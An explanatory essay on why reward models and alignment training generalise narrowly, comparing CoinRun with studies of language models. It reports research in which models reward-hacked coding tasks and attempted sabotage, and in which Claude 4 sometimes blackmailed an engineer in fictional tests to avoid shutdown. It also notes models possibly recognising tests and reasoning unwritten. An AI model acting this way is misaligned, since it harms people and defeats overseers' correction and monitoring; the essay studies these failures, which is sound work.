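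Perfect correlations in text are easiest to find in datasets that researchers built to contain them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. A language model trained on about 4,000 of these reviews learned to predict a positive opinion whenever the word "ambiance" appeared. This was supervised training rather than preference training, but the reviews have the same fault as levels that always place the coin at the end, because two features always occur together. The remedy is also to add examples that separate the features, which here could come from the thousands of reviews that the filter removed.

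### Training pairs that break the correlation

Text is much easier to edit than a video of a game, so researchers can produce the missing examples themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the version with more jargon, padding or another unwanted feature was marked as worse. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, stayed about the same. However, most of the disagreement remained, and the researchers had to identify the five features first.

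*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) states the aim of such methods exactly. Let Z be an irrelevant feature, such as length, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

In the two-weight model of CoinRun, invariance to reaching the end of the level means that w_e is zero. Ordinary comparisons fix the sum of the weights at 4, so w_c must be 4. The invariance condition removes the ambiguity because somebody has already identified the end of the level as irrelevant.

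Another method starts from the intended goal, so researchers don't have to list the misleading features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked a language model to list the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrote answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, creating pairs with a known winner. For a second set of pairs, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie, because neither answer was now useful. This discourages the reward model from giving points for style alone.

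| Reward model, based on Gemma-2-9B | RewardBench accuracy | Safety questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.22% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
| With both kinds of added pair | 87.84% | 87.14% | 94.39% |

The new reward model also did better than an earlier augmentation method on 21 of 23 tests that altered the wording or layout of the inputs without changing their meaning. Its accuracy was still about a fifth lower on the altered versions than on the original benchmark. When Srivastava and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred the new model's pick 44.79% of the time and the standard model's 21.88%, and the rest were ties. Picking from 32 answers puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than training a policy on it, and in the robot experiments, reward models with high accuracy failed when policies were trained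 on them.

A change to the intended feature would work in CoinRun too. Take a clip in which the character gets the coin at the right-hand end, and make a copy without the coin. The character reaches the end in both clips, so w_e cancels and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(original preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_c))

With the proxy weights (0, 4), P is 0.5. When a person picks the original, training on that choice raises w_c and doesn't change w_e. Training on ordinary clips keeps the sum of the two weights at 4, so w_e falls as w_c rises. The designer needs to know that the coin matters, but doesn't need to suspect that the end of the level is the proxy.

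This depends on removing the coin and nothing else. In their theoretical analysis, Srivastava and colleagues assume such clean edits, under which the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features. In practice, a rewrite that makes an answer more thorough usually also makes it longer. The tie-labelled pairs are partly meant to correct for this, and leaving them out made the reward model less robust. *DynaCF* (2026), which also trains reward models on altered answers, keeps only alterations that stay close to the original and, for mathematics and code, preserve elements such as numbers.

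The edited clips would fix only the reward model. The policy would still need to train on levels with a moved coin, because running to the end is the best the character can do in a level with no coin.

### From chat to agentic tasks

The nearest equivalent in language models is a policy that trains on conversations and then has to act on its own. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it in real coding environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including attempting sabotage. RLHF with chat-like prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Using more varied RLHF prompts was one of the remedies that worked.

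The original fault in that experiment was a reward that the model could earn by cheating, so it differs from CoinRun's. The failed repair is more like CoinRun, because when every prompt looks like a conversation, a model that behaves well only in conversations earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Anthropic's model Claude. In one set of tests, Claude plays an AI agent in a fictional dilemma and can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 sometimes did so. Nearly all the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless had been ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat.

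Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for such conduct: their behavioural training had rewarded it by accident, it was a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training had left a gap that the model filled with expectations from its pretraining text. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Further reinforcement learning improved behaviour, which counts against the first two explanations. In one test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the character rather than the situation.

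To reduce the misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
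| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the model turning down a temptation very like those in the test. Choosing the examples with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in such situations. If so, it had the same weakness as the policy, and using it to train the policy on more dilemmas might not have fixed the problem.

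The examples with ethical reasoning nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a broader range of situations. A low misbehaviour score on the test had become weaker evidence of good behaviour in general. Similarly, a CoinRun agent trained on levels that put the coin in one new spot could learn to check that spot, though Shah and colleagues' agents learned a more general behaviour from a modest range of coin positions.

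### Reasons, documents and stories

In the data in the table's last row, the user, rather than the model, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. The model explains what it would recommend and why, but never acts on its own or uses a tool. Training on this advice matched the best result from the much larger set of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model scored best of those compared on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

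The quality of the reasons seems to matter more than the quality of the questions. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions gave a rate of 2%, which was within the margin of error. Hwang and colleagues found that attaching reasons to comparisons helped a simulated robot's reward model to tell size from colour. Reasons may help in a similar way here by linking a good action to a principle that also applies elsewhere.

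Kutasov and colleagues generated other training texts that contained no examples of the model answering anyone: documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. They trained models on these as if they were ordinary pretraining text. A large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (This test had a different starting point from the table.) The stories were not about blackmail, and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but it is unclear which properties of the stories produced it.

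In a further experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to the chat prompts used in training and made the accompanying instructions more varied. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the request. Behaviour on the agentic tests still improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount. The added text made the presence of tools a less reliable sign that the rules from chat didn't apply, much as varied wall colours would stop a robot from associating one colour with its goal.

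Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that such documents can determine which values a model adopts when later training is compatible with more than one set. They trained models on documents about a specification of intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications. The fine-tuning examples fit both sets of values, just as a CoinRun level can fit both goals. Designers can thus choose part of a language model's inductive bias by writing text. They have no comparable way to explain to a CoinRun network that starts from random weights that the goal is to reach the coin.

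How far these results generalize is disputed. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These are general judgements rather than measured rates, but they come from someone at a company with much experience of such training.

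Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. The agents tuned their methods on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

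These findings are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues. An agent that reduces deception on several benchmarks has a good description of the failure and several different tests of it. Training against one kind of dilemma is narrower, and the audit covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Targeted training appears to work reasonably well on new examples of a known failure, but there is less reason to expect it to fix failures that nobody has described.

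### How far the comparison with CoinRun goes

Language models are better placed than the CoinRun agent to learn the intended goal from human preferences. Their pretraining text discusses honesty, theft and helpfulness in many situations, so preference training doesn't have to create these concepts from a few thousand comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues could ask a language model what makes an answer good because it had already learned a usable concept of factual accuracy. A network trained only on ordinary CoinRun levels doesn't need to represent the coin separately from the wall.

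People can also write prompts about situations that no model has encountered. ReQueST's generator could not reliably produce kinds of images absent from its recordings, but a person can describe a new dilemma to a language model in a minute and ask for two answers to compare. Someone still has to think of the situation or have a language model propose it.

But pretraining supplies proxies as well as intended goals. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in science fiction often do. A model can have a concept of honesty without pursuing honesty, just as an agent can detect a coin without seeking it. Documents and stories may help by changing which familiar pattern the model follows.

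Being able to write prompts is also less of an advantage in long agentic tasks, because a prompt fixes only the opening of the task. After fifty steps, the situation depends on what the model has done and how other people or programs have responded. Designers can write a history of those fifty steps and ask the model to continue from there, but the history may differ from any that the model would produce itself. They can also let the model run and collect judgements, but rare situations will still seldom occur, and a person may have to read a long record to judge a single decision. Kim and colleagues' loop makes successive batches of answers more informative, but their analysis treats a whole answer as a single action and does not cover environments that change in response to what the model does.

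### What observations of whole pipelines cannot isolate

Langosco and colleagues could change only the coin's position. Developers of commercial language models often change several stages of training between versions, including pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning on many tasks. This makes it harder to tell what caused a difference in behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the idea that the training was too narrow, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the researchers' experiments on a single starting model are better evidence.

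Even those experiments provide little evidence about preference comparisons, because most of the gains came from fine-tuning on written responses or from documents. A model guided by a constitution wrote most of that text. The experiments show that other kinds of input can generalise further than demonstrations of correct behaviour, but not how far comparisons of agentic behaviour would have generalised if a well-calibrated reward model had scored that behaviour.

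Behavioural tests also don't establish which goal a model has learned, because a model that avoids blackmail may have learned either a principle against it or a way to recognise tests. Reading the model's written reasoning can help distinguish the two, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This is one reason the interpretability team wants to examine models' internal activity directly.

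A simpler experiment could separate a fault in the reward model from a fault in the policy. Researchers could train one reward model on comparisons of chat alone and a second on comparisons of both chat and agentic behaviour, then use each to train two copies of the same policy, one on chat prompts and one on both kinds of prompt. If, under the second reward model, the copy trained only on chat misbehaved in agentic tasks while the other behaved well, the policy would have lacked training on agentic prompts. If the copy trained on both kinds of prompt behaved well only under the second reward model, the first would have lacked human judgements of agentic behaviour.
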